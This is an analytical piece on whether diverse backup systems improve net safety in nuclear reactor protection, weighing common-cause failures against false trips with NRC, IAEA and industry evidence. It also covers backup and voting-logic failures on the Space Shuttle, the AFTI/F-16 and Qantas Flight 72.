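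### A frozen sensor reading

John Bickel, a nuclear engineering consultant, had better data on operating time for one family of protection computers. In Nuclear Engineering International, he reviewed the record of the core protection calculators that the reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering designed in the 1970s. These computers use several measurements to calculate how close the fuel is to overheating, and trip the reactor if the margin becomes too small. Bickel's first dataset covered 1.27 million hours of reactor operation at seven plants, or about 145 reactor-years. He later extended it to span 1979 to 2008.

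The extended review drew on 208 event reports, covering 76 automatic reactor trips and 40 events with common-cause failures. The count of 76 does not separate false trips from necessary ones. The common-cause failures mostly came from familiar problems, such as calibration errors, outdated limits and temperature sensors that had become slow to respond. Together, calibration, hardware and data-handling errors outnumbered hidden software errors by more than 30 to 1. Using different software in a backup would not prevent most of these failures.

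Bickel found one hidden software fault, which engineers introduced when they changed the software to use backup sensors. In the original design, the computer raised an alarm when it detected a failed sensor, and staff put the affected channel into its tripped state until they fixed the problem. This made a false shutdown more likely, because the channel was already voting to trip, but it did not leave the plant relying on a bad measurement.

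The revised software switched to the backup sensor if the main one failed. If the backup failed too, the computer used the last good reading and could keep doing so indefinitely. If several sensors had failed, it might have calculated the safety margin from old readings while conditions in the reactor grew worse. Tests before release did not reveal the error, but a software review found it after the program had been running for more than 2,700 hours, or nearly four months.

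The fault did no harm. It could have caused a missed demand only if several sensors had failed from a shared cause and the plant had then needed that part of the protection system, and neither happened. Bickel estimated the chance of a missed demand at about 1 in 55,000 per demand. This figure is the product of the number of sensor-failure combinations that could expose the fault (eight), the chance of each combination, the rate of such software errors and the 2,700 hours. It is rough because the error rate comes from a single event.

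This was an integration fault, because the error lay in the rule for choosing between readings. It shows how an extra source of information can weaken a safeguard. But it is not clear evidence against diversity, since Bickel does not describe the backup sensors as different in design from the main ones, and a second sensor of the same type would have needed a similar rule.

The estimate also depends heavily on how quickly someone finds the fault. If it had remained for ten years, the same calculation would give a chance of about 1 in 1,700 per demand. Bickel describes two errors in older relay circuits at Millstone 1 in Connecticut that lasted about that long. In one, the failure of a single relay could have kept the plant's main electrical breakers open after a loss of power, when the emergency generators needed to supply equipment. In the other, crossed wires would have sent emergency cooling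 water into a broken pipe loop instead of an intact one. Analysts found both errors during a risk study, before either circuit had to work in an accident.

Bickel uses these cases to argue that hidden design faults also occur in equipment that isn't digital. A designer who backs up a computer with relays therefore cannot assume the relays are free of such faults, though two examples from one plant cannot show which technology has more of them.

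### The backups that plants added after 1984

The most direct evidence about diverse backups comes from the 1984 rule on anticipated transients without scram. In such an event, a fairly ordinary disturbance requires a shutdown, but the protection system fails to provide one. In 1980, after ten years of study, NRC staff suggested that severe events of this kind might be unacceptably frequent. Shutdown failures at Browns Ferry in Alabama that year and at Salem in New Jersey in 1983 strengthened the case for a rule. At Salem, an operator shut down the reactor by hand about 30 seconds after the automatic system failed.

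The required equipment depended on the type of reactor. Owners of pressurized-water reactors, which keep their coolant under enough pressure to stop it boiling, had to add separate circuits to stop the turbine and start auxiliary feedwater. Owners of those designed by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox also had to install a diverse scram system, which shuts down the reactor independently of the main protection system. Owners of boiling-water reactors had to add another way to insert the control rods and another way to reduce power by stopping the pumps that circulate water through the core.

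The NRC expected these diverse backups to cause false trips and included them in its cost estimate. Its later review shows that they did, but much less often than expected. The review put the cost of replacement electricity at $500,000 a day for two to six days per trip. Adjusted to the 102 plants in the review, the expected cost of false trips was $212 million, and the actual cost was $24 million. At those prices, the actual cost corresponds to between 8 and 24 false trips across the country, compared with an expected 71 to 212. The review does not describe the individual trips, so it is unclear which devices caused them or whether any led to further trouble.

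By the time of the review, no reactor protection system had failed completely since 1984. The record therefore contains no case in which a backup had to replace a failed protection system, though it does contain some false trips by the backups. Such a record would be likely even if the backups were well worth having. The NRC's highest average estimate for any make of reactor was about one protection system failure in 48,000 demands, for Westinghouse plants. At that rate, the country's 102 reactors, averaging half an automatic scram each per year, would have about one failure every 900 years.

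The estimate could be too low because it excludes the failure at Salem. Including Salem, Westinghouse plants had one failure in 10,182 demands up to 1995. Dividing failures by demands gives a rate nearly five times the estimate. A single event therefore greatly affects how valuable a backup appears.

Reducing the number of scrams also proved very effective. The NRC concluded that the eightfold fall in automatic scrams reduced risk more than the equipment added to limit the consequences of a failed shutdown did. This comparison did not include the diverse scram systems, which the NRC counted as part of shutdown reliability. But it suggests that a backup that often tripped the turbine by mistake could undo some of its own benefit by creating more occasions for a shutdown to fail.

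A false alarm can also lead operators to use an emergency procedure when they do not need it. In ten years of reports, the NRC found only one case in which operators had entered the procedures for a failed scram. It happened at Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, where a loss of instrument power left operators unable to confirm that the control rods were in. While following the procedure, they lowered the reactor's pressure without anticipating that pumps would then inject cold water, although the procedure included a warning that injecting water could cause a power surge. The mistake did no harm because the rods had gone in. The case is weak evidence about diverse equipment, since a power failure caused the false alarm, but it shows that people can make dangerous mistakes while responding to a hazard that does not exist.

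### Did the diverse scram systems do more good than harm?

The NRC estimated that the main protection system at Combustion Engineering plants would fail about once in 100,000 demands, and that the diverse scram system made a failed shutdown about ten times less likely. It used an average of half an automatic scram per reactor-year and about a 50% chance that other measures would fail to control the accident. By a rough calculation from these figures, a diverse scram system prevents about one severe accident in 400,000 reactor-years.

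The review gives no separate false-trip figure for diverse scram systems, so the calculation must use the average for all the added equipment. If the 8 to 24 false trips occurred over about ten years at 102 plants, each reactor averaged one every 40 to 130 years. The backup improves net safety if the chance that a false trip leads to an equally severe accident is less than about 1 in 9,000 at the higher trip rate, or 1 in 3,000 at the lower one. At Palo Verde, a Combustion Engineering plant, that chance is at most 1 in 11,000, which meets both conditions. San Onofre, also a Combustion Engineering plant, meets them by a wider margin.

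This favours the diverse scram system, but the margin is not always large. If false trips had been as common as the regulator expected, the condition would have been about nine times stricter, between 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 83,000. Palo Verde's ceiling would then be too high to show whether the condition was met. The calculation also ignores the chance that an operator shuts down the reactor by hand. In a study of Westinghouse plants that the NRC cites, allowing for operators made a failed shutdown about four times less likely. A similar effect here would reduce the benefit of the backup and make the condition about four times stricter. But if the main system failed once in 10,000 demands, the backup would prevent about ten times as many accidents.

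Comparing similar plants with and without a diverse scram system would give better evidence. The NRC decided in December 1984 that Westinghouse plants did not need one, so they could be a comparison group. But Westinghouse reactors differ from the others in more than this, such as in how much pressure their relief valves can release. The NRC review gives the same average of 0.5 automatic scrams a year for all four manufacturers' plants. This is apparently an industry-wide figure, so it can't be used to tell whether plants with the extra system tripped more often.

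Even a careful comparison of trip rates would measure only part of net safety. Plant records show that digital faults occur, that changing a system to use backup sensors can create a hidden fault, and that diverse backups sometimes trip plants without cause. They don't show whether diversity raised total risk, because that also depends on how many severe accidents the backups prevented, and such accidents are too rare to count.

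## How do nuclear engineers and regulators decide whether a diverse backup is worth having?

Engineers and regulators cannot tell from plant records whether a diverse backup lowers total risk, so they must rely on analysis. They disagree mainly about how likely identical computers are to fail together and how much trouble the backup itself may cause.

### Why digital protection systems often get a backup

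A reactor protection system usually has several divisions, which are separate sets of equipment that do the same job. In a digital system, every division may run the same application program and operating system. The IAEA warns that all of them can then execute the same fault at once.

According to the IAEA, these systems are also so complex that designers cannot show that shared computer faults won't be the main reason a system fails to act. The case for a backup therefore depends more on the lack of proof that software failures won't happen than on a record of them. In the limited operating experience available, the IAEA found no direct link between digital safety equipment and failures that could lead to a common-cause failure. But it notes that such failures are extremely rare and that nobody has yet done a rigorous statistical analysis.

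Designers decide whether a plant needs a backup by going through the events in its safety analysis, such as a loss of feedwater or a broken pipe. For each event, they assume that a shared fault stops the protection system from acting and calculate what would happen to the reactor. If the result is unacceptable, the plant needs another way to respond. The backup may cover only some of the main system's functions, chiefly those for the more frequent events. Designers also consider how much time operators would have to act by hand and how close the plant would come to a point where a small change makes the accident much worse.

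The kind of backup depends on which flaw the designers fear. A backup against software errors can use the same sensors as the main system, but a backup against wrong requirements needs another way to detect the accident. The IAEA cites a study in which potential common-cause failures often came from misunderstanding basic plant requirements, a mistake that can affect even diverse systems.

### The IAEA's criteria for a backup

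The IAEA advises designers to keep the backup simple, although it admits that nobody has a measure of simplicity. It suggests, for example, giving the backup only the functions it needs, with few inputs and adjustable settings, and making it easy to test. Even useful features add complexity. Software that checks itself for faults can make a system more reliable, but the extra code may contain errors of its own.

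Designers set a target for false actuation, which may be as strict as the main system's. They also have to decide how well the backup must tolerate a single random failure. They may require only that the backup still respond to a hazard, or also that the failure not cause a false trip.

According to the IAEA, the backup's limits should be set so that the main system acts first, because operators can then follow what is happening. Setting the backup to act later probably also prevents some false trips, because a small error in its reading is less likely to trigger it.

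Deciding which system should take priority is harder because the right answer can differ between functions, so the IAEA wants designers to analyze each function separately. They have to consider what happens if either system fails to act, if either acts when it shouldn't, and if the two send contradictory commands. They also have to decide when an operator's manual command should override an automatic one.

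Maintenance can undo the separation between the two systems. If technicians calibrate both with the same faulty instrument, both will act at the wrong point. The IAEA also suggests that plants may need to prevent staff from testing the main system and the backup at the same time.

Countries have not agreed on how much diversity is enough. The IAEA describes designs ranging from a small backup that shares nearly all its sensors with the main system to a backup that performs almost the same functions as the main system and has its own sensors, rooms and supporting equipment.

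### Bickel's calculation

John Bickel, the consultant who reviewed the core protection calculators, argued that reactor designers were aiming for a level of reliability that brought no benefit. In Nuclear Engineering International, he estimated how the chance of a failed shutdown depends on the computers that decide whether to trip the reactor.

For an automatic shutdown, the sensors must detect the problem, the logic must send a signal, the breakers must cut the power that holds up the control rods, and the rods must fall. If any of the first three steps fails, an operator can still trip the reactor by a separate route. If the rods jam, neither the automatic system nor the operator can insert them. Since each failure is unlikely, Bickel added the probabilities:

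chance of failed shutdown = (sensors + logic + breakers) × operator + rods

He used values consistent with NRC-sponsored risk models. The sensors fail in 1 of 10,000 demands, the breakers in 1.4 of 100,000 and the rods in 1.2 of a million. The operator fails to trip the reactor in 1 of 100 cases. The table gives his formula's results for different levels of logic reliability, with and without an operator who can intervene.

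| Chance that the logic fails | Failed shutdowns per million demands, without a manual trip | Failed shutdowns per million demands, with a manual trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,115 | 102 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,115 | 12.3 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 615 | 7.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 215 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 125 | 2.4 |

Bickel then used risk models for four US plants designed by Combustion Engineering to find out how these failures affect core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year. Core damage frequency fell steadily as the chance of logic failure fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Lowering that chance below about 5 in 10,000 produced no further measurable decrease. He therefore proposed 5 in 10,000 as a realistic target for the logic and argued that existing operating experience could support it.

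Bickel attributed the levelling-off to the sensors, breakers and rods becoming the dominant causes of a failed shutdown, but this does not fully agree with his own formula. At 5 in 10,000, the logic still causes about two-thirds of failed shutdowns, and perfect logic would reduce them from 7.3 to 2.3 per million. Core damage frequency must level off mainly because most core damage in these models comes from accidents in which the reactor does shut down, or in which the logic plays no part. For example, a large pipe break stops the chain reaction by itself as the coolant boils away, and a loss of electrical power releases the rods without any signal from the computers.

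The practical advice may still be right for these four plants. If failed shutdowns cause only a small part of the risk, money spent on near-perfect logic would do more good elsewhere. But the point at which the curve levels off depends on the plant. The IAEA says that failed shutdowns could be among the dominant accident sequences for some types of reactor. In that case, better logic would keep lowering the total risk.

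The calculation also supports a case against diversity less than it seems to, because Bickel's target of 5 in 10,000 assumes that an operator can trip the reactor by a route that doesn't use the failed equipment. That route is itself a diverse backup, and it reduces failed shutdowns from 615 to 7.3 per million. Without it, the same reasoning would be far less acceptable.

Bickel's figures are more useful for judging an automatic backup added to the manual one. Even a perfect automatic backup would leave at least 1.2 failed shutdowns per million demands, because the rods could still jam. It could therefore prevent at most about 6.1 failures per million demands. Under the assumptions in the NRC's review of the 1984 rule, it would prevent at most one severe accident in about 650,000 reactor-years. This is fairly close to the earlier estimate of one in 400,000 for the diverse scram systems at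 the same make of plant, so the backup would have a small benefit.

### Doubts about very low failure rates

Some reactor designers have claimed much lower failure rates than Bickel's target. Britain's Health and Safety Executive challenged one analysis in which the main protection system failed in 1 in 100,000 demands and its diverse backup in 1 in 10,000. If the two fail independently, both fail in 1 in a billion demands. Bickel considered this figure pointless because jammed control rods are at least a thousand times more likely than that.

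Even a rare shared weakness would also make this figure far too low. If a single weakness disabled both systems in one demand in a million, they would fail together about a thousand times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would imply. A designer who wants to claim such a low rate has to show both that each system is very reliable and that almost nothing could disable the two together.

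Engineers have practically no way to collect direct evidence for such rates. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in no more than 1 of 100,000 demands, they would need about 300,000 demands without a failure. Bickel's target would require about 6,000. The 102 US reactors in the NRC's review together had about 50 automatic shutdowns a year, so even 6,000 demands would take more than a century.

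Bickel instead estimated the chance of failure from how often faults arise and how long they last before a test finds them. For regularly tested equipment, the average chance of failure is about half the fault rate multiplied by the time between tests. For example, if a disabling fault arises once in a million hours and staff test the equipment monthly, the chance is about 4 in 10,000. A modest amount of operating experience can therefore support a figure close to Bickel's target.

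However, the method works only for faults that the tests can find, and a dormant software error may pass every test. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected to the method for this reason. Bickel cited the 30-to-1 ratio in his records to argue that leaving out hidden software errors made little difference. But that ratio depends on a single software error, and people are more likely to notice a badly calibrated sensor than a hidden fault that has never caused a failure, so the true ratio could be much lower.

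This uncertainty weakens the arguments both for and against a backup. A designer cannot show how much the backup helps simply by multiplying two unproven failure rates. A critic who says the main system is already too reliable to need a backup also relies on an unconfirmed failure rate.

### Preventing software failures instead of backing them up

Much of the US industry's case for restraint is that engineers have other ways to deal with common-cause failures. In its 2010 report, EPRI argued that the usual approach relies too heavily on diversity, which "necessarily adds complexity". It preferred to start with defensive design, meaning features that remove whole classes of software fault or prevent faults from being triggered.

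One example is a protection computer that repeats the same fixed cycle of work and sends the same amount of data whether the plant is running normally or having an accident. Some software errors appear only when a computer becomes overloaded or performs tasks in an unusual order. An accident that doesn't change the workload is less likely to trigger them. EPRI describes the aim as software that is very unlikely to behave unsafely, rather than perfect software. Such features usually don't make the system more complex.

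EPRI also doubted that diversity does much to protect against wrong requirements. Citing its own December 2008 report, it added that, judging by operating experience, other aspects of implementing and managing digital systems were more troublesome than software.

This is a case for using diversity selectively. EPRI accepted that some types of diversity give significant protection and that preventive measures may miss some important causes of failure. It recommended combining preventive measures with diversity where needed. It also hedged its view that defensive design gives better protection, using words such as "arguably" and "may".

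The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), a draft by the US industry's trade association, takes a similar position. It adds that diverse systems cost money to run and divert resources from work that matters more for safety. Under the draft, engineers would first identify the unsafe actions a digital system could take and estimate how much each risk needs to fall. They would then use those estimates to choose protective measures for each cause, which could include diversity where the analysis supported it.

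The association cites a tenfold fall in the average core damage frequency of US plants between 1992 and 2020 as evidence that concentrating on the most important risks works. The fall does not show that plants can safely omit diverse backups, because the backups that the 1984 rule required were in service during that period. Automatic shutdowns had also become much less common. Many things changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from the average how much each one contributed.

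The critics have a financial interest in the decision. Plant owners pay for diverse systems and lose income when a false trip stops a reactor, and they fund EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. Électricité de France, which runs a large fleet of reactors, prepared EPRI's 2010 report under contract. Regulators may favor requiring a backup, because they would share the blame for an accident but don't pay for the backup.

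Like plant owners, the IAEA and some researchers funded by the US Department of Energy complain about complexity. In *Sensitivity and Importance Measure Analyses for Various Design Architectures*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) examined a reactor trip system and a system that starts emergency equipment, each in a diverse and a non-diverse version. They accept that diversity can reduce and possibly eliminate common-cause failures, but note that it makes a plant more complex and may be costly. Comparing the same system with and without diversity is a good way to measure the benefit. But their stated aim was to measure the effect on reliability, and judging net safety also requires counting the accidents that false signals start.

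### A model that includes false signals

Tyrväinen and Björkman (2024), in *Probabilistic risk model for digital I&C architecture*, counted both kinds of error in a model of a simplified boiling-water reactor. The plant and its failure data are invented so that research groups in several countries can compare their methods on the same case.

The model plant has three systems that can signal for a shutdown or emergency cooling: a primary protection system, a diverse protection system and a simple hard-wired backup. The primary system already consists of two different subsystems. A separate control system runs the main feedwater pumps during normal operation. An accident begins when main feedwater stops, either because the equipment fails or because a control or protection system stops it by mistake.

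In the model, core damage occurs about once in 18,000 years. All the control and protection systems together contribute 9.3% of this risk, but only 0.18% excluding the false signals that start accidents. False signals therefore contribute about 50 times as much risk as failures to respond. Most of the risk from false signals comes from the normal control system, which is not a safeguard. The diverse protection system contributes about 1.9%, nearly all by stopping the feedwater when nothing is wrong.

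These percentages don't show that the diverse system does more harm than good, because it may be part of the reason failures to respond are rare. Tyrväinen and Björkman did not run the model without the diverse system, but their figures can be used to estimate roughly what would happen. Accidents in which all three signalling systems fail occur about once in 70 million years. The diverse system is unavailable in about 1% of events, including those in which one fault both stops the feedwater and disables the system. Without it, accidents in which the other two systems fail would be about 100 times as frequent, or once in roughly 700,000 years.

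The diverse system's false signals cause core damage about once in 900,000 years, so the system prevents slightly more core damage than it causes. The difference is much too small to mean anything when the data are invented. But the estimate does show that the harm from a diverse system's false signals can be about as large as its benefit, even in a model where the system works 99% of the time when the plant needs it.

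If the plant had no hard-wired backup, the diverse system's benefit would exceed its harm by more than ten to one. The hard-wired backup fails in about 8% of demands, so without it the diverse system would have about 12 times as many accidents to prevent, while its false signals would cause no more accidents than before. In this model, a diverse system is clearly worth adding to the primary system alone, but has little net value once the plant has another backup.

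Part of the benefit also disappears if the systems are less independent than they look. In their main model, Tyrväinen and Björkman assumed that the primary and diverse protection systems never fail from a shared cause. In another version, they allowed some shared hardware failures and used a scoring method to set the beta-factor, the fraction of failures that are shared. An analyst scores defences such as design differences, physical separation and staff training, and a formula converts the scores into a beta-factor. When only the scores for redundancy and diversity differed, the beta-factor was 2.1% for identical modules within one primary subsystem and 0.38% between the primary and diverse systems.

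The beta-factor between the different systems is only about five times lower because different designs can still share maintenance mistakes or poor working conditions. Even this small shared fraction made accidents with a failed shutdown about ten times as frequent, though they remained a small part of the total risk. The scores come mainly from expert judgement, so 0.38% is an estimate, not a measurement of how often diverse systems fail together. It still suggests that assuming complete independence can greatly exaggerate the benefit of diversity.

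The priority devices that combine the signals proved more important than the systems that send them. All signals for emergency cooling pass through these devices, which come in two designs and choose between conflicting commands. When Tyrväinen and Björkman assumed that some failures could affect both designs, the risk from failures to respond rose from 0.18% to 0.87% of the total. Adding another diverse system would not help much with these failures, because its signals would have to pass through the same devices.

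The model also shows how a priority rule can cause harm. The devices give the primary system's commands priority over those from the backups. In an additional analysis, the primary system could falsely command a safety system to stop after an accident had begun, and commands from both backups would then have no effect. Giving the backups priority would prevent this, but their false commands could then override a primary system that was working correctly.

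### What the US regulator accepts

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides the staff who review digital systems that plant owners want to install. It covers common-cause failures from hidden design defects, and reviewers have to consider both loss of function and false operation.

The NRC treats the two effects differently. For a loss of function, the applicant assumes that the defect disables the safety system during an accident or a more ordinary disturbance. For a false operation, the applicant assumes that the plant is running normally until the false operation starts the trouble. These assumptions keep the analysis manageable but leave out a false operation that happens during a separate accident. The applicant would have to treat an order that wrongly stops an emergency pump as a loss of function.

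The NRC tells reviewers not to assume that failing to act is always worse than acting by mistake. In its example, one division of an emergency cooling system starts by mistake while the display falsely reports that the whole system has started. Operators may need longer to understand and correct this than if no signal had been sent.

The commissioners who head the NRC set the basic policy on digital common-cause failures in 1993 and expanded it in May 2023. They approved, with changes, a staff proposal to let applicants use risk estimates to decide how much protection a system needs, including the option of not installing a diverse automatic system. The 2024 guidance puts this into practice, and an applicant now has several other ways to deal with a possible common-cause failure:

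- Build enough diversity into the digital system itself.
- Test the system so thoroughly that no hidden defect could remain.
- Use another technical measure, such as a timer that puts equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding.
- Rely on an existing system or on operators, if they can respond in time.
- Show that the consequences would stay within the plant's safety limits.
- Show that the failure would add very little risk.

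Testing is a realistic option only for very simple devices, because it has to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with only 20 on-off inputs has more than a million combinations, not counting the order in which they occur. Relying on an existing system may be easier, because many plants already have the equipment that the 1984 rule required. If that equipment responds to the same events and does not share the new system's defect, the owner may not need another backup.

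Under the risk option, a common-cause failure counts as "not risk significant" if it raises core damage frequency by less than one in a million per year and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material by less than one in ten million per year. The applicant can calculate these increases by assuming the failure is certain to occur, which avoids having to estimate its probability.

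Reactor trip logic would almost certainly fail that test if the operator were the only backup. If the logic never worked, the reactor needed to be shut down once every two years, the operator failed 1% of the time and other measures then failed half the time, there would be one core-damage accident every 400 years on average, which is 2,500 times the limit.

The applicant may instead use a cautious probability below one, but has to justify it. With the same assumptions, the logic would meet the limit if it failed in fewer than about 4 in 10,000 demands, which is close to Bickel's target. If the analysis didn't count on the operator to act, the failure rate would have to be below 4 in a million. The need for an automatic backup may therefore depend on whether the regulator trusts the operator to act in time and accepts a failure rate that is very hard to prove for software.

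If a failure would add significant risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate, the NRC still requires a diverse means of protection, which can be a manual action. The policy also calls for displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the digital system, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative. Plants will therefore usually keep a diverse manual backup, even under the more flexible policy.

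The NRC does not have a reliable formula for how much diversity is enough. In 2010 it published a method for scoring a system's diversity, but it warns reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the method and that an applicant should not rely on it alone. Reviewers have to judge whether two systems are different enough to avoid the same failure.

The guidance is also stricter about whether a new backup will work than about how often it may act falsely. Its four conditions for accepting a backup cover the equipment's quality, its difference from the main system, its ability to control the accident, and the priority of commands where the two systems share equipment. None limits the rate of false trips. Reviewers separately check that the consequences of a false operation are acceptable, but many false trips can increase a plant's risk even if it can withstand each one.

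## How have backups and voting logic caused trouble in aircraft and spacecraft?

An analyst can include a priority device or a comparison between channels in a probability model only if they know how it can fail. Investigations of aircraft and spacecraft show some of these failures in detail, because flight recorders and computer memory let engineers reconstruct events almost second by second. Four well-documented cases involve backups, computers that check one another, or rules for choosing between sensors. The trouble arose between two different designs in the first case, but mainly among identical computers or sensors in the other three, so those three are better evidence about voting than about diversity.

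### The Space Shuttle backup that could not start

The Space Shuttle's main flight software ran on four identical computers. NASA wanted the spacecraft to work fully after one failure and return safely after a second. A majority vote needs three computers, so the designers started with four. But all four ran the same program, so a single software error might have stopped them all in flight. In 1976 the project decided to load separately written software into a fifth computer.

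Garman, deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, describes in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981) how this backup delayed the first launch. IBM wrote the primary software and Rockwell wrote the backup, each with its own operating system. The backup was only partly diverse, because both companies worked from the same requirements, used the same programming language and compiler, and wrote for the same type of computer.

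The primary operating system always ran the most urgent task first and interrupted or delayed the others, which helped it cope with overloads. The backup gave each task a fixed slot in a repeating cycle. To be ready to take over, the backup had to follow the flight by monitoring the data that the primary computers requested from the sensors. If a request came at an unexpected time, the backup stopped using data from that connection, so that a failing primary could not feed it bad data. Programmers therefore had to make the primary software's requests more predictable, but they did this late in development and did not convert every task.

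On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, astronauts and technicians tried to start the backup, but it could not synchronise with the primary. The error was in the primary, although engineers first suspected the backup because the primary had been running for almost 30 hours without trouble. When the first computer started up, it calculated a starting time for its repeating tasks. It should have used its own clock, but a leftover queue entry gave it a time slightly in the future. The calculated starting time then appeared to have already passed, so the operating system moved it one cycle later.

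Nearly every task now ran one cycle late. A few unconverted tasks, including the one that collected commands from the ground, still ran on time. The backup registered their requests as one cycle early and ignored the data on two of the four main groups of connections.

The error came from two changes to a routine that seemed unrelated to starting times. The first, about two years before the flight, put the entry in the queue. The second, a year later, slightly lengthened a delay, which created a 1-in-67 chance of the error whenever the first computer started. Most tests skipped the full start-up because it was expensive. The problem apparently occurred in a laboratory about four months before the flight, but nobody recognised it.

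Restarting the computers cleared the fault, and the Shuttle flew two days later. Garman did not consider the fault critical to the flight, and *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, an account published in 2006, calls it "otherwise benign". Without a backup that depended on precise timing, the launch would probably have gone ahead. The delay was a drawback of diversity, since another copy of the primary software would have scheduled its work the same way. But the delay hurt nobody, so it did not reduce net safety.

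Starting the backup also exposed an error that engineers had missed in two years of work on the primary. Garman lists starting the backup as one of two ways to test for the timing fault. A second design can therefore help engineers find faults before a flight, a benefit that the formulas for missed demands leave out.

A similar clash in flight could have been more dangerous. Under heavy load, the primary could still make requests at irregular times, which was normal and usually harmless but could make the backup stop following the flight. If the primary failed, the astronauts had to decide quickly whether to switch, because the backup stayed ready for only a short time. They could not switch back, even if the change was a mistake. The usual advice in doubtful cases was to stay with the primary.

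According to Garman, people on the project still disagreed about whether the backup had raised net reliability. Neither side had a measurement to settle it. The backup protected against an error common to all four primary computers, but it also made the system more complex, and the primary might have matured better without it "either as a complicating factor...or a crutch". "Crutch" suggests a worry that people relied on the backup instead of improving the primary. Still, almost everyone who worked on the primary felt more comfortable having the backup.

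### Identical computers that rejected one another

Timing can also make computers of the same design disagree. The AFTI/F-16 was a modified fighter that NASA, the US Air Force and the US Navy used to test digital flight controls. Three identical computers calculated how to move the control surfaces. Earlier systems used at least four channels to keep working fully after any two failures, and the designers hoped to do the same with three. If the digital system failed, an analog backup that did not depend on the software could take over.

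The three computers were asynchronous, meaning each ran on its own clock and read its sensors at slightly different moments. *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System* (Mackall, 1988) explains how this led to trouble on the aircraft's 44th flight. The pilot was flying at 170 knots with a rudder pedal fully pressed. Below that speed, the software gradually removed the pilot's pedal commands to keep the aircraft controllable. Sensor noise and the difference in timing gave the computers speed readings up to 3 knots apart, so each let through a different amount of the pedal command. These commands set the starting values for further calculations, so the three computers' outputs drifted apart.

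Each computer compared its output with the others' and classified the other two as failed, although no hardware had failed. The aircraft should then have switched automatically to the analog backup, but another design error in the software that managed the channels prevented this. The designers had assumed that two computers could not fail at the same time, so the software could not handle an apparent double failure. The pilot could not reset the system and landed safely with a single digital channel in control.

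The disagreement arose among copies, so it is not evidence against diversity. The analog backup was diverse, but it failed to engage when needed because the software that selected it was built on the designers' mistaken assumption, which is an integration fault. Switching to the backup might not have been much better than staying with the one digital channel, because the specification allowed poorer handling from the backup. A paper on the same aircraft, *Design implications from AFTI/F-16 flight test*, describes a trade-off between simplicity and capability in such backups.

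Before flight 44, the comparison logic had falsely reported a single failed channel three times. Engineers had also worried that timing differences might make several channels appear to fail, but the programme accepted the risk. The specification set reliability requirements for component failures but not for false reports of failure.

On another occasion, a software switch in the roll controls changed position in one channel but not in the others, and the system again reported a hardware failure. The engineers tried to fix this by having the three computers vote on the switch's position. Because of a coding error, each computer kept using its own setting instead of the voted one, and extensive simulation did not reveal the error. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre, the system falsely reported a failure again.

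Perhaps the clearest harm from an added layer came from an aircraft's small emergency power supply, meant for the rare case in which both generators and the batteries failed. Relays set to trip at 35 volts protected the flight controls against excessive voltage. When a pilot practising for an engine failure switched on the emergency power unit at high engine speed, the emergency supply surged to 36 volts, and the relays disconnected both it and the normal supply. The voltage then rose to 40 volts, which kept the relays open, and the flight controls ran on batteries until the aircraft landed safely.

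Every component worked within its specification, but the emergency supply caused the loss of the normal supply when the aircraft needed only the normal one. The coverage model describes this danger, in which a fault in a backup disables the main system. But the harm came from connecting both supplies to the same protective action, so an emergency supply identical to the normal one could have caused it too.

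Mackall judged that design oversights caused more problems, and more serious ones, than hardware failures or coding errors did. This is strong evidence that engineers need to examine the connections between channels as carefully as the channels themselves. It does not show what share of problems design oversights typically cause in aircraft in service, because the AFTI/F-16 was a research aircraft with new technology and engineers changed its software repeatedly during the tests.

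### The false readings on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Airbus A330 had three identical units that supplied flight data to its control computers. At 37,000 feet, one of the units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later the computers pushed the nose down so abruptly that almost everyone not wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured. Twelve of them were seriously hurt and another 39 received hospital treatment.

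The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs the event. The most important false reading was of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the A330 has a safeguard that lowers the nose to reduce it. On this flight, the false reading triggered the safeguard when it wasn't needed.

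For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, so one bad unit could not have much effect. The designers chose a different rule for angle of attack because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both sensors on the right might give similar but wrong values, and the middle value would then be wrong too. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with checks to exclude bad readings.

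In the manufacturer's simulation of the first dive, a false reading passed those checks as follows:

1. Sensor 1's reading jumped from about 2.3° to 50.6°. Because this was far from the middle value, the computer ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so the computer did not reject the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer accepted the average of the current readings from sensors 1 and 2 without comparing them with sensor 3 or limiting the size of the change. A second spike was present at that moment, so the average was about 26°.

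The computer responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. The protection function commanded 4° of nose-down movement from the elevators, the surfaces at the tail that control pitch. A separate function, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added another 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's attempts to raise the nose had no effect. The aircraft pitched down again within three minutes, though less severely.

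Sensors 2 and 3 were both working, so taking the middle value would have excluded the spikes. The more complicated rule protected against two sensors being wrong together, but it could let one wrong sensor control the aircraft. Reviews, simulations and tests during development had not found this flaw.

The false readings also set off checks inside the flight control computers. Each of the three primary computers had one part that sent commands and another that checked them. The two parts read the sensors at slightly different times, so the spikes made them disagree, much as noise and timing had done to the AFTI/F-16 channels. The checks withdrew some functions from computers that were working as designed, and one of the secondary computers eventually took over control of the elevators. The system also reverted to a simpler mode without the angle-of-attack protection, and the loss of that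 protection made the second dive weaker.

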